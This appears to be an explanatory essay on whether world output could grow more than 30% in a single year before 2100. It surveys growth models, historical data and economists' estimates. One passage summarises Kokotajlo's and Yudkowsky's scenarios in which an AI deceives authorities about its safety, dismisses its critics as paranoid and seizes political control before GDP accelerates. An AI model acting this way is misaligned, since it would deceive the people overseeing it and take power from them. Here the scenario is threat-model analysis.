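# Will gross world product grow more than 30% in a single year before 2100?

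## What 30% growth in world output would mean, and what history suggests

Gross world product (GWP), the global equivalent of gross domestic product (GDP), is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most human jobs could raise that rate tenfold before 2100, while most economists expect growth to stay near its recent rate or slow somewhat for the rest of the century. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson called the fast scenario explosive growth and asked whether economics gives any reason to rule it out. The report was published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation with an interest in AI risk.

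This growth is "real", meaning adjusted for inflation, so if every price doubled and nothing else changed, GWP would stay the same. Real output can rise because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings, or because the same labour and capital produce more. Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

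### The 130% test

An exact version of the claim is that in some year before 2100, gross world product (GWP) will exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The forecasting site Metaculus uses that wording in a question listed beside *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a bet by the economist Bryan Caplan on nearly the same terms, running to the start of 2043.

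The test compares output with its previous peak, rather than just the year before, so that rebounds don't count. Suppose a war or a pandemic cut world output from 100 to 70, and it recovered to 95 the next year. Output would have grown 36% in a year, but the world would still be poorer than before the crash. To pass the test, output would have to reach 130.

World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30%. One year of 30% growth equals almost nine years of growth at 3%. Davidson illustrates faster growth with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. Only one year of growth above 30% is needed for the answer to be yes, even if growth then falls back to 3%. A larger but slower increase in output could fall short of that threshold. For example, if AI doubled world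 output over a decade and then had no further effect (what economists call a level effect, rather than a lasting rise in the growth rate), it would add only about 7% a year during that decade.

A boom confined to the United States would almost certainly fall short of 30% world growth. The US accounts for roughly 26% of world GDP at market exchange rates, according to the polling company Gallup. If the other 74% grew at 3%, US output would have to rise by 107% in one year to bring world growth to 30%. US growth of 30% would bring it to only 10%. Even if the European Union (18% of world GDP) and China (17%) boomed alongside the US, all three would have to grow by 47%. Economists often convert currencies at purchasing power parity instead, which values the same haircut equally in Lagos and Boston. That reduces the US share to about 15%, so US output alone would have to nearly triple.

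### Is GWP a good sign of transformative AI?

Many people use a 30% year as shorthand for AI having transformed the world, but abundance in one small sector could change people's lives greatly and add little to GWP. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so when a product becomes very cheap, even a huge rise in its quantity can add little to the total. Suppose a sector's real output rises tenfold while its share of spending stays at 5%. At the original prices, that would add 45% to total output. If statisticians update the weights as the price falls, it adds 12%, because the total rises by a factor of 10^0.05, or 1.12. With weights updated this way, the sector would have to grow about 190-fold to raise world output by 30% on its own. If the whole tenfold rise fell between two annual updates, the averaging formula in the US national accounts would give an increase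 of about 23%.

Some gains are never priced. The economist William Nordhaus argued that standard measures miss much of the improvement in the quality and variety of goods. Brad De Long, who built an early GWP series, made a rough correction by adding an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) omits this correction because quality also improved before 1800. The correction adds only 0.7% a year, and missing gains of that size would not keep 30% growth from showing up in the statistics, although AI might produce unpriced gains much faster than the industrial era did.

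Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI forecasting, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people worried about AI should care about the "point of no return", when humans lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, and that this could well come before GWP speeds up. Faster growth requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, along with new products, tests and factories. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could do nothing for growth and still become the power behind a political faction. It might only need to convince the authorities that its safety measures work and that its critics are paranoid. As a precedent, Kokotajlo notes that European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, yet GWP growth only picked up strongly around 1850.

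The precedent is weaker than it appears. A reader of the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, pointed out that world population grew by 0.18% a year in the period before 1700 and by 0.41% a year from 1700 to 1820, so the acceleration had arguably already begun. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the leading countries is a better measure than GWP, since growth would presumably speed up there first.

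Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, goes further. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, he expects "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". He argues that regulation and reluctance keep useful AI out of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when approval takes months. On this view, AI has its full effect on the economy only when a system can get around such barriers, and the world then ends before that effect appears in GDP statistics.

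Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead expects world output to double over some four-year period (about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year. He argues that incredibly powerful AI will be preceded by slightly worse AI, which would already transform both production and military power. Kokotajlo considers a similar objection, that AI has many more ways to be useful than to seize control, so some economic effect should come before a takeover. He replies that by the time AI has automated, say, 30% of human tasks, those tasks may include the ones needed for a takeover.

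This dispute is about how fast AI improves compared with how fast firms and governments adopt it, and GWP data cannot settle it in advance. The objections are mostly reasons why AI could be transformative, or fatal, without a 30% year. They include hardly any reason to think a 30% year could happen without a transformation, because GWP covers housing, food, medicine and manufacturing as well as software, and a rise of that size requires enormous physical change. A 30% year would therefore be strong evidence of transformative AI, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence against it.

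### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The historical case for explosive growth starts from the fact that 3% annual growth is itself recent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If this pattern is naively extended, growth would reach 30% in a few decades. Growth whose percentage rate rises over time is called super-exponential.

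David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, turned the pattern into a statistical model. The data start in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), which makes a world economy of $1.6 billion, and end in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. In rough form the model is:

growth rate = s × GWP^B + δ + random shocks

Here s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that reinvestment is, δ is depreciation, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold.

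If we leave out depreciation and the shocks, a positive B implies hyperbolic growth, in which output passes every finite level before a fixed date. For example, if the growth rate doubles with every 3.5-fold rise in output, each such rise takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the one after that 25, and so on, and the total never exceeds 200 years.

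*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that, even with random shocks, the fitted model puts the chance of output never becoming infinite at about 1 in 10^69. The median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the median date for the first year of 30% growth is slightly earlier, 2043.

Roodman does not believe output can become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that some neglected factor must eventually matter. In one simulation, adding natural resources that production uses up made output collapse instead of explode. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968.

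### The loop from ideas to people, and how it broke

The usual explanation for why a bigger economy would grow faster starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. Every farmer can use the design of a plough, for example, while only one at a time can use the plough itself. In an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output, doubling the labour, capital and skills creates a second copy of the economy and doubles output. Doubling technology as well makes each copy twice as productive, so output quadruples. In Roodman's worked example, the economy then reinvests this larger output, which triples every input from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold, from 4 to 36.

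The example works because all the inputs are accumulable, meaning that they increase when output increases, as machines do through investment. It also needs increasing returns, where doubling the accumulable inputs more than doubles output. For most of history people were an accumulable input too. Better farming fed more children, and more people had more ideas about farming. In Davidson's illustration, every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small population might take 3,000 years to have the first 100 ideas, a larger one 1,000 years to have the next 100, and a still larger one only 300 years to have another 100.

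The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. Most of the world later went through the same change, which demographers call the demographic transition. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. Extra output now made people richer but no longer led them to have more children. Capital and technology kept accumulating, but in Davidson's account those two alone did not have increasing returns, and growth in income per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

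Semi-endogenous growth models explain why growth did not speed up after 1880 even though population kept rising. In these models, research drives technology but ideas get harder to find, so the number of researchers must keep rising just to hold growth constant. Roodman is less satisfied with this explanation, noting that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person hardly changed.

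Some independent evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had developed in isolation. Davidson reports that the regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. There are 120 ways to order five regions, so chance would produce a perfect match less than 1% of the time. This is suggestive, but there are only five data points, and the regions with more people probably had more land and more species to domesticate, which could have helped their technology directly.

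### How far to trust the extrapolation

Much of the long-run curve of world output is guesswork. Roodman used subsistence income for the earliest dates and filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. That assumption fails in at least one known case. The series has world income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although the Black Death probably made Europe's survivors richer. One set of error margins for historical population estimates is plus or minus 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

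Roodman checked whether errors of that size matter by scaling the historical figures down and then up in line with the margins. The explosion date moved only to 2050 and 2043. But this check shifts every figure in the same direction, so it tests the level of the ancient numbers much more than the shape of the curve, which the argument depends on. Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. In that case, the record shows one great acceleration in recent times, and the smooth climb before it results partly from how scholars estimated the missing figures.

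A history of separate steps would look much like that. Robin Hanson, an economist, modelled world output in 2000 as a sum of exponential modes, each with its own constant growth rate. Each faster mode starts out tiny and eventually overtakes the slower ones. Other economists describe a single switch. In a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, limited land holds back growth until technology is good enough for firms to adopt methods that need less land. Davidson accepts that such theories give less reason to expect AI to raise growth, because they contain no general loop for AI to restart. But a theory of this kind can still imply very fast growth. Hanson extended the sequence and suggested that output in the next mode would double in a matter of days.

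The recent data are better, but they fit the smooth curve badly. Roodman refitted the model at each date using only earlier observations, then compared the next observation with the model's predicted range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while all four observations since 1990 were low in the predicted range. The median projected year of explosion also moved later, from 2031 using data through 2000 to 2047 using data through 2019.

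The model misses the recent slowdown because growth in it depends on the size of the economy and not on how fast the economy has lately been growing. Its median prediction for growth in 2020 was about 7%. Actual GWP growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous two decades, and growth in the leading economies was nearer 2%. This matters a great deal for the date. In the simple version of the model, without shocks or depreciation, the time until growth reaches 30% is (1/g − 1/0.3)/B, where g is today's growth rate. Halving g more than doubles the wait. Davidson reran the full model with growth in 2020 forced down to observed rates, and the results come out somewhat later than the formula's:

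| Growth assumed for 2020 | First 30% year by the formula | Median in simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% (the model's own figure) | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% (recent world average) | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% (leading economies) | 2105 | 2110 or later |

Correcting for recent growth delays the 2043 date by three to nearly seven decades, and the larger correction moves it past the end of the century. Davidson does not present the adjusted versions as better models, since the last few decades may have been unusually slow. But they do show how much the 2043 date depends on faster growth than the world economy has recently had.

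Even the later dates assume that more output still leads to more people, or to something that does their work. That link broke in rich countries about 140 years ago, and the growth record does not show when AI might restore it.

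## Why AI that replaces labour could make output grow explosively

AI could restore that link by letting firms build workers. Suppose AI can do nearly all the work people now do, including physical work. Firms can then spend part of their output on more AI workers, as they now do on machines, so more output leads to more labour for the first time since the demographic transition. Because workers can share ideas, this brings back increasing returns, and growth speeds up.

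Davidson describes this as the old loop between ideas and people, with AI systems in place of people. The argument rests partly on the shaky record of ancient growth and partly on economic models. Davidson took models that economists had designed to explain the steady growth of the past century and changed one assumption, letting capital substitute very effectively for labour. The modified models typically produced explosive growth.

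Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out the conditions in more detail, using the same 130% test. Both were at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. They also answer the objection that electricity, cars and computers never sped up growth in the leading economies. They argue that labour is the most important input to production and also the one that investment cannot increase, and that none of those inventions changed this. AI that only helped people work faster would not change it either, so nearly everything below depends on AI being able to replace them.

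### Why harder research does not break the loop

Erdil and Besiroglu's first model has one equation for output:

Y = A × K^β

Y is output and A is technology, measured by TFP. K is capital, which here includes the computers and robots that do people's jobs. The exponent β is roughly the percentage by which output rises when capital grows by 1%. Economists usually put β at about 0.3 today, because extra machines are of limited use without extra people to run them. If machines did all the work, β would be close to 1, since doubling every factory, machine and AI worker would create a second copy of the economy.

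Another equation describes research:

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ × A^(−φ)

I is the output spent on research. λ measures how much faster technology improves when research spending rises, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The ratio λ/φ matters most, because a lasting 1% rise in research spending eventually raises technology by about λ/φ per cent. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this ratio at about 0.32 for the US, so doubling research spending eventually makes technology only about 25% better.

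Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1, so with λ/φ at 0.32, any β above 0.68 is enough. If capital and research spending both double and β is 1, the extra capital doubles output and better technology raises it another 25%, to 2.5 times its original level. If β is 0.68, output exactly doubles and growth stays exponential. With today's β of 0.3, output rises by only 54%, which is why capital and ideas have not accelerated growth without more people.

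Falling returns to research would stop the acceleration only if something else, such as a shortage of land, also kept β well below 1. Copying the economy already doubles output, and even a small improvement in technology makes it more than double.

The acceleration could still be too slow to reach 30% this century. With Bloom and colleagues' figures (λ = 1 and φ = 3.1), growth in this model rises roughly with the fourth root of output, so output must rise about 10,000-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold. Growth would take about 125 years to reach 30% if it started at 3% a year, but less than 30 years if it started at 10%. The research loop is too weak to raise growth from 3% to 30% by 2100 on its own, so much depends on how far growth jumps when firms first begin to build AI workers.

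### How cheap an AI worker must be

The size of that jump depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu's second model leaves out technical progress, so all growth comes from building more AI workers and more capital:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L counts workers, both human and AI. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and spends it on capital and on AI workers, which cost c dollars each to build. Growth is fastest when 70% of the savings goes on AI workers. With A set to match US output, capital and employment in 2019, growth exceeds 30% a year if

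c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The average American worker accounts for about $110,000 of output a year, so a machine that did the same work for a one-off $15,000 would pay for itself within months. The proceeds could then buy more of these machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker would cost $15,000, based on Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second and on the cost of computation on Nvidia's H100 chip, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023. They assume the AI's software is as efficient as the brain. At $15,000, the economy has to save 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country. But Carlsmith's higher estimates are ten times larger. With those, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced, so the condition fails at 2023 prices.

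Computation has probably become cheaper since. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which its price halves about every 2.5 years, and if that has continued, the same AI worker costs about $6,500 at the end of 2026. They left out the cost of robots, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the best humanoid robots at about $100,000 and reckon that one working around the clock could put in five times a person's hours. Adding these figures to the formula gives:

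| Assumptions | Cost per AI worker | Savings needed for 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-guess brain, 2023 chip prices | $15,000 | 20% |
| Best-guess brain, 2026 chip prices | $6,500 | 11% |
| Tenfold brain, 2023 chip prices | $150,000 | 100% |
| Tenfold brain, 2026 chip prices | $65,000 | 56% |
| Best-guess brain, 2026 chip prices, one robot each | $106,500 | 79% |
| The same, with one robot per five workers | $26,500 | 30% |

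For physical jobs, the robot matters much more than the chips. Robots should get cheaper with mass production. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if robot prices fell about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, as solar panel prices did, they would drop by more than 97% by the time factories were making a billion robots a year.

The table also leaves out wear and obsolescence. If AI workers and machines lost 30% of their value each year, the required savings would double. That rate is realistic for chips, since Erdil and Besiroglu assume they are used for three years. East Asian countries have saved 40% of their output, but Western countries rarely save close to that much.

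Because the model uses US data, it describes growth in a leading economy, and the rest of the world might lag. If an economy the size of the US grew at 35% a year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, world growth would take about ten years to reach 30%.

Another difficulty is who would consume all this output. When population doubles, output can double because twice as many people buy the same things. If the new workers are AI systems that buy nothing, each human has to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth significantly harder if AI fails to speed up research. But they point out that raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology.

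### How fast factories, robots and chips could double

The number of factories, power plants and robots must double about every 2.6 years to keep up with 30% annual growth, unless better technology gets more out of each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for the research group Forethought, call this an industrial explosion. They note that power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting permits, and that Tesla's Shanghai car plant took ten months. In their example, automated factories could build an equal set of factories in two years at full capacity, and they use 75% of their capacity to do this. The stock of factories then grows 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years.

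This example only just passes the 30% threshold, and small changes to its assumptions would bring growth below it. If the factories took three years to copy themselves, growth would be about 20%, while a copying time of one year would give 75%. If they took two years but devoted only 40% of their capacity to copying, which is closer to the savings rate of a very thrifty country, growth would be 18%. The example also covers only the automated factories, which would have to become most of the economy before GWP grew at the same rate.

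Robots could finance their own expansion faster than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a $100,000 robot does work worth $250,000 a year, or five times a $50,000 salary, and costs $25,000 a year to run. Such a robot would earn back its price in under six months. Wages for that work would fall as robots multiplied, but the value of a robot's work could drop by nearly 80% and still pay for 30% annual growth in the number of robots. This assumes the robot can do the job as well as a person.

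The stock of chips is already growing much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 3.3-fold a year. But that growth started from a small base, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers. Chip production also cannot indefinitely outgrow the economy that pays for it.

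Delays between saving money and having finished equipment matter more than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. In their equations, a three-year delay cuts growth from 30% to about 19%, and getting back to 30% takes nearly twice the savings. They call the effect minor, even though they put the typical delay at a few years. The best precedent for rapid growth is China, which sustained about 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years. China relied on human workers and copied existing technology from elsewhere, so its record is weak evidence both for and against explosive growth from AI.

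Energy and land limit how large the economy can become, but they are less of an obstacle to one year of 30% growth. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy that people use, and only 1.5% of habitable land is built up. Output could therefore grow by a factor of nearly 100 with no improvement in efficiency, enough for more than 15 years of growth at 30%. Copper is scarcer. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising energy use 100-fold with solar panels would take 20 billion tons of copper, while reserves, known deposits and estimated undiscovered deposits total about 6.6 billion. That is still enough for a 30-fold rise in energy use, and poorer ores or substitutes could support a larger one.

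An unforeseen bottleneck is harder to rule out. Growth rates rose about 30-fold after the start of the agricultural era before slower population growth held them back. From this single case, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 40% chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth rates rise another tenfold. Their final estimate of the chance that shortages of inputs such as land, energy or capital prevent explosive growth is lower, between 10% and 33%.

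Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts much faster growth, with the economy doubling every month or so, which would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. The workers are brain emulations, software made by scanning a human brain in fine detail and simulating its cells. Emulations can be copied quickly, so growth depends on how fast factories can reproduce themselves. The forecast assumes that scanning and simulation succeed, that emulations are cheap to run, that competition pushes firms to copy them freely, and that factories can reproduce in weeks rather than the two years in the example above. MacAskill and Moorhouse think doubling times that short are physically possible, since fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week, but they concede that factories, unlike fruit flies, need planning permission. In Hanson's less extreme 2001 model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise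 it, growth rises from 4.3% a year to something on the order of 40% once machines do most jobs.

### What other growth models predict

Academic models of very capable AI mostly produce faster growth, but many stop short of 30%. In 2018 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, AI that automates research can make output infinite at a finite date under certain conditions. But growth can stay limited even when nearly everything is automated, if the remaining tasks are essential. A 2020 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek covers models whose results range from a moderate acceleration to infinite output.

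*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could affect growth. In its baseline scenario, AI takes over tasks in order of how much computation they need and can do all of them after about 20 years. Growth rises to about 18% a year, which would double world output in just over four years but still fall short of the 30% threshold. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) groups a "Baseline AGI" scenario with forecasts of "explosive" or super-exponential growth, so "explosive" does not always mean more than 30% a year.

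Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) combines computing power, automation and economic growth in one simulation. The simulated investors decide how much to spend on chips, and they face higher costs if they expand quickly. Users can set the parameters, so GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions lead to explosive growth than for forecasting it.

Several papers from 2026 focus on AI that automates AI research, which could happen well before robots can do most physical work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one makes researchers in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software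 research and automating just 5% of the other sectors led to a singularity (infinite output at a finite date) within six years. If that is right, explosive growth could begin with far less automation than the basic argument assumes.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating only if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and its staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out at 9% per point, and a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But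 the 9% is an average over the period, and the effect of each point appears to be rising, so the latest value could be higher.

Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might add little to GWP. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making algorithms more efficient, while its usefulness in the rest of the economy improves much more slowly.

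The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the loop can produce a singularity as easily as such models imply. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he points out that each trip around the loop takes time, because one AI system has to help build the next. However large the improvements, AI capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks towards zero. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related problem, which is that only so much research can happen at once. These are good reasons to distrust predicted dates for infinite output, but they matter less for 30% growth. Ord shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity, and a growth rate that keeps rising in that way would eventually pass 30%.

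### The odds these authors give

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at above 10% in the main text and about 30% in an appendix. Both figures allow for the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI never arrives. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson gave human-level AI a better than 30% chance of arriving in time. A one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows would then be enough to reach the 10% minimum.

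Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. In the same paper they call explosive growth "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly everything. On their scale that phrase means 33% to 66%, and they consider anything under 20% unreasonably low. The two estimates are compatible only if they also think such AI has at least a 76% chance of arriving this century, since 66% of 76% is about 50%.

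## Bottlenecks, slow adoption and the case for modest growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds depend on AI doing nearly all work. Many economists expect that people will still have to do some essential tasks, or that firms and governments will take decades to use AI fully. Either could keep growth far below 30%. These economists often accept that AI itself will improve quickly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

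### How a few tasks can limit total output

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If it is above 1, firms can get around a scarce task by using more of the others, but if it is below 1, the scarce task limits total output, however plentiful everything else becomes. Economists use the terms "Baumol bottleneck", after William Baumol, and "weak link" for an essential task that is hard to improve.

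Suppose a journey has ten legs of one hour each, and nine of them become instantaneous. The journey is now ten times faster, but it still takes an hour, and further progress on those nine legs can't shorten it. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. If everyone who worked on those nine legs can now help make the last one ten times faster, the whole journey becomes 100 times faster than it was originally.

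In general, if people must still do a fraction f of tasks and the rest become nearly free, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is linked to the elasticity σ by σ = 1/(1−ρ). With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), output rises 100-fold. If the tasks are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, it rises tenfold. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive an equivalent formula, and another for the case where workers and machines stay where they are. With 90% of tasks automated, the two formulas give:

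| Elasticity | Gain if resources move | Gain if they stay put | Years of 30% growth in the larger gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | 26 |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 10-fold | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | 27-fold | 2.7-fold | 12.5 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 10-fold | none | 9 |

A 100-fold gain averages 30% growth a year only if it happens within about 17.5 years. Spread over 50 years, it averages less than 10%. An uneven rise could take longer than 17.5 years and still include one year above 30%.

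The larger gains depend on workers and capital moving freely to the remaining tasks and being just as useful there. In practice, a radiologist can't quickly become a plumber, and extra workers don't help with every task. The formula also assumes that the list of tasks is fixed and that energy, land and materials don't run short.

### How much the weak links slow growth

Computers are the standard example of how a weak link limits productivity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make the owner 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. AI may be the next in a long line of inventions that have kept US growth near 2% a year without raising it.

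Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, counted as half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Jones and Tonetti get 18% by counting cognitive labour as a third of GDP and setting the elasticity at 0.3.

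These figures depend heavily on the elasticity. In the second calculation, the gain would be 50% with an elasticity of 0.5 and 238% with 0.75. The calculation also holds everything else constant, so the displaced workers produce nothing. If everything that AI freed up moved to the remaining tasks and was equally useful there, the 18% would become nearly 80%.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as automation spreads, with automation and new ideas each leading to more of the other. To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT list essential tasks and estimate what share of them machines did in each year. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth did not speed up. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines instead improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income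 becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In slides from May 2026, Jones updated growth in the fast case to 13% by 2040.

The fast case would bring 30% growth to the US well before 2100, so the simulations are much better evidence against explosive growth in the next decade than against it this century. But that case begins with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual US rate. The slow case also has a fragile basis. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two.

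A lot depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If people must always do 5% of all tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that models like Davidson's get explosive growth from knife-edge assumptions about returns to inputs. With full automation, the returns in Erdil and Besiroglu's model are well above the level needed for acceleration, so this objection looks too strong. But a permanent human bottleneck would steadily lower the returns to adding machines, and could push them back below that level.

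In Davidson and colleagues' model of linked research sectors, growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks quickly enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that it will. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post treats past automation as a poor guide because earlier machines were built for single jobs, while AI can transfer what it learns from one job to another. Jones, by contrast, expects some work to stay human for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused dementia patient through the night. The 2040 date requires very fast progress in robotics, but even if robots arrived 30 years later than the post predicts, growth could still become explosive before 2100.

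### Benjamin Jones's exchange with Davidson

Open Philanthropy asked Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, to review Davidson's report. Jones called 30% growth "very unlikely", and he and Davidson then debated why.

Jones and Davidson first disagreed about whether the earlier tenfold rise in growth is a precedent for another. Jones argued that such ratios depend on very uncertain ancient figures, and become infinite if early growth was zero. In Jones's view, history clearly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth.

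Jones's main objection was bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine, yet food has become so cheap that farming has shrunk from about half of US GDP to a couple of per cent. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used a higher elasticity of substitution between tasks (two-thirds) and got a fourfold rise, enough for about five years of 30% growth. That figure assumes workers stay in their current tasks, and it would double if they could move to the others.

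Jones also doubted that more machines would help with every task. Adding self-driving cars doesn't get anyone across town sooner, and may cause traffic jams. Faster travel needs new inventions, which may need slow experiments. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build one.

Davidson replied, as Erdil and Besiroglu later did, that raising everyone to the living standard of the rich would need no new inventions. If everyone consumed $1 million a year instead of an average of about $10,000, output would rise 100-fold, which is equivalent to 30% growth a year for 18 years. Davidson thought this would need little new infrastructure, but that is hard to believe given how many large houses and private flights it would involve. Jones objected that poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict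 and weak property rights, and that AI offers no obvious cure for these.

Much of the review concerns growth that stays at 30% for decades, but the 130% test requires only one year. Jones conceded that 30% growth for a limited period, such as ten years, would be "more plausible". In a later interview for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Jones accepted that robots with human-level physical and mental abilities could bring "really rapid growth".

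### Why ten-year estimates are so low

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise TFP by only 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
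| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

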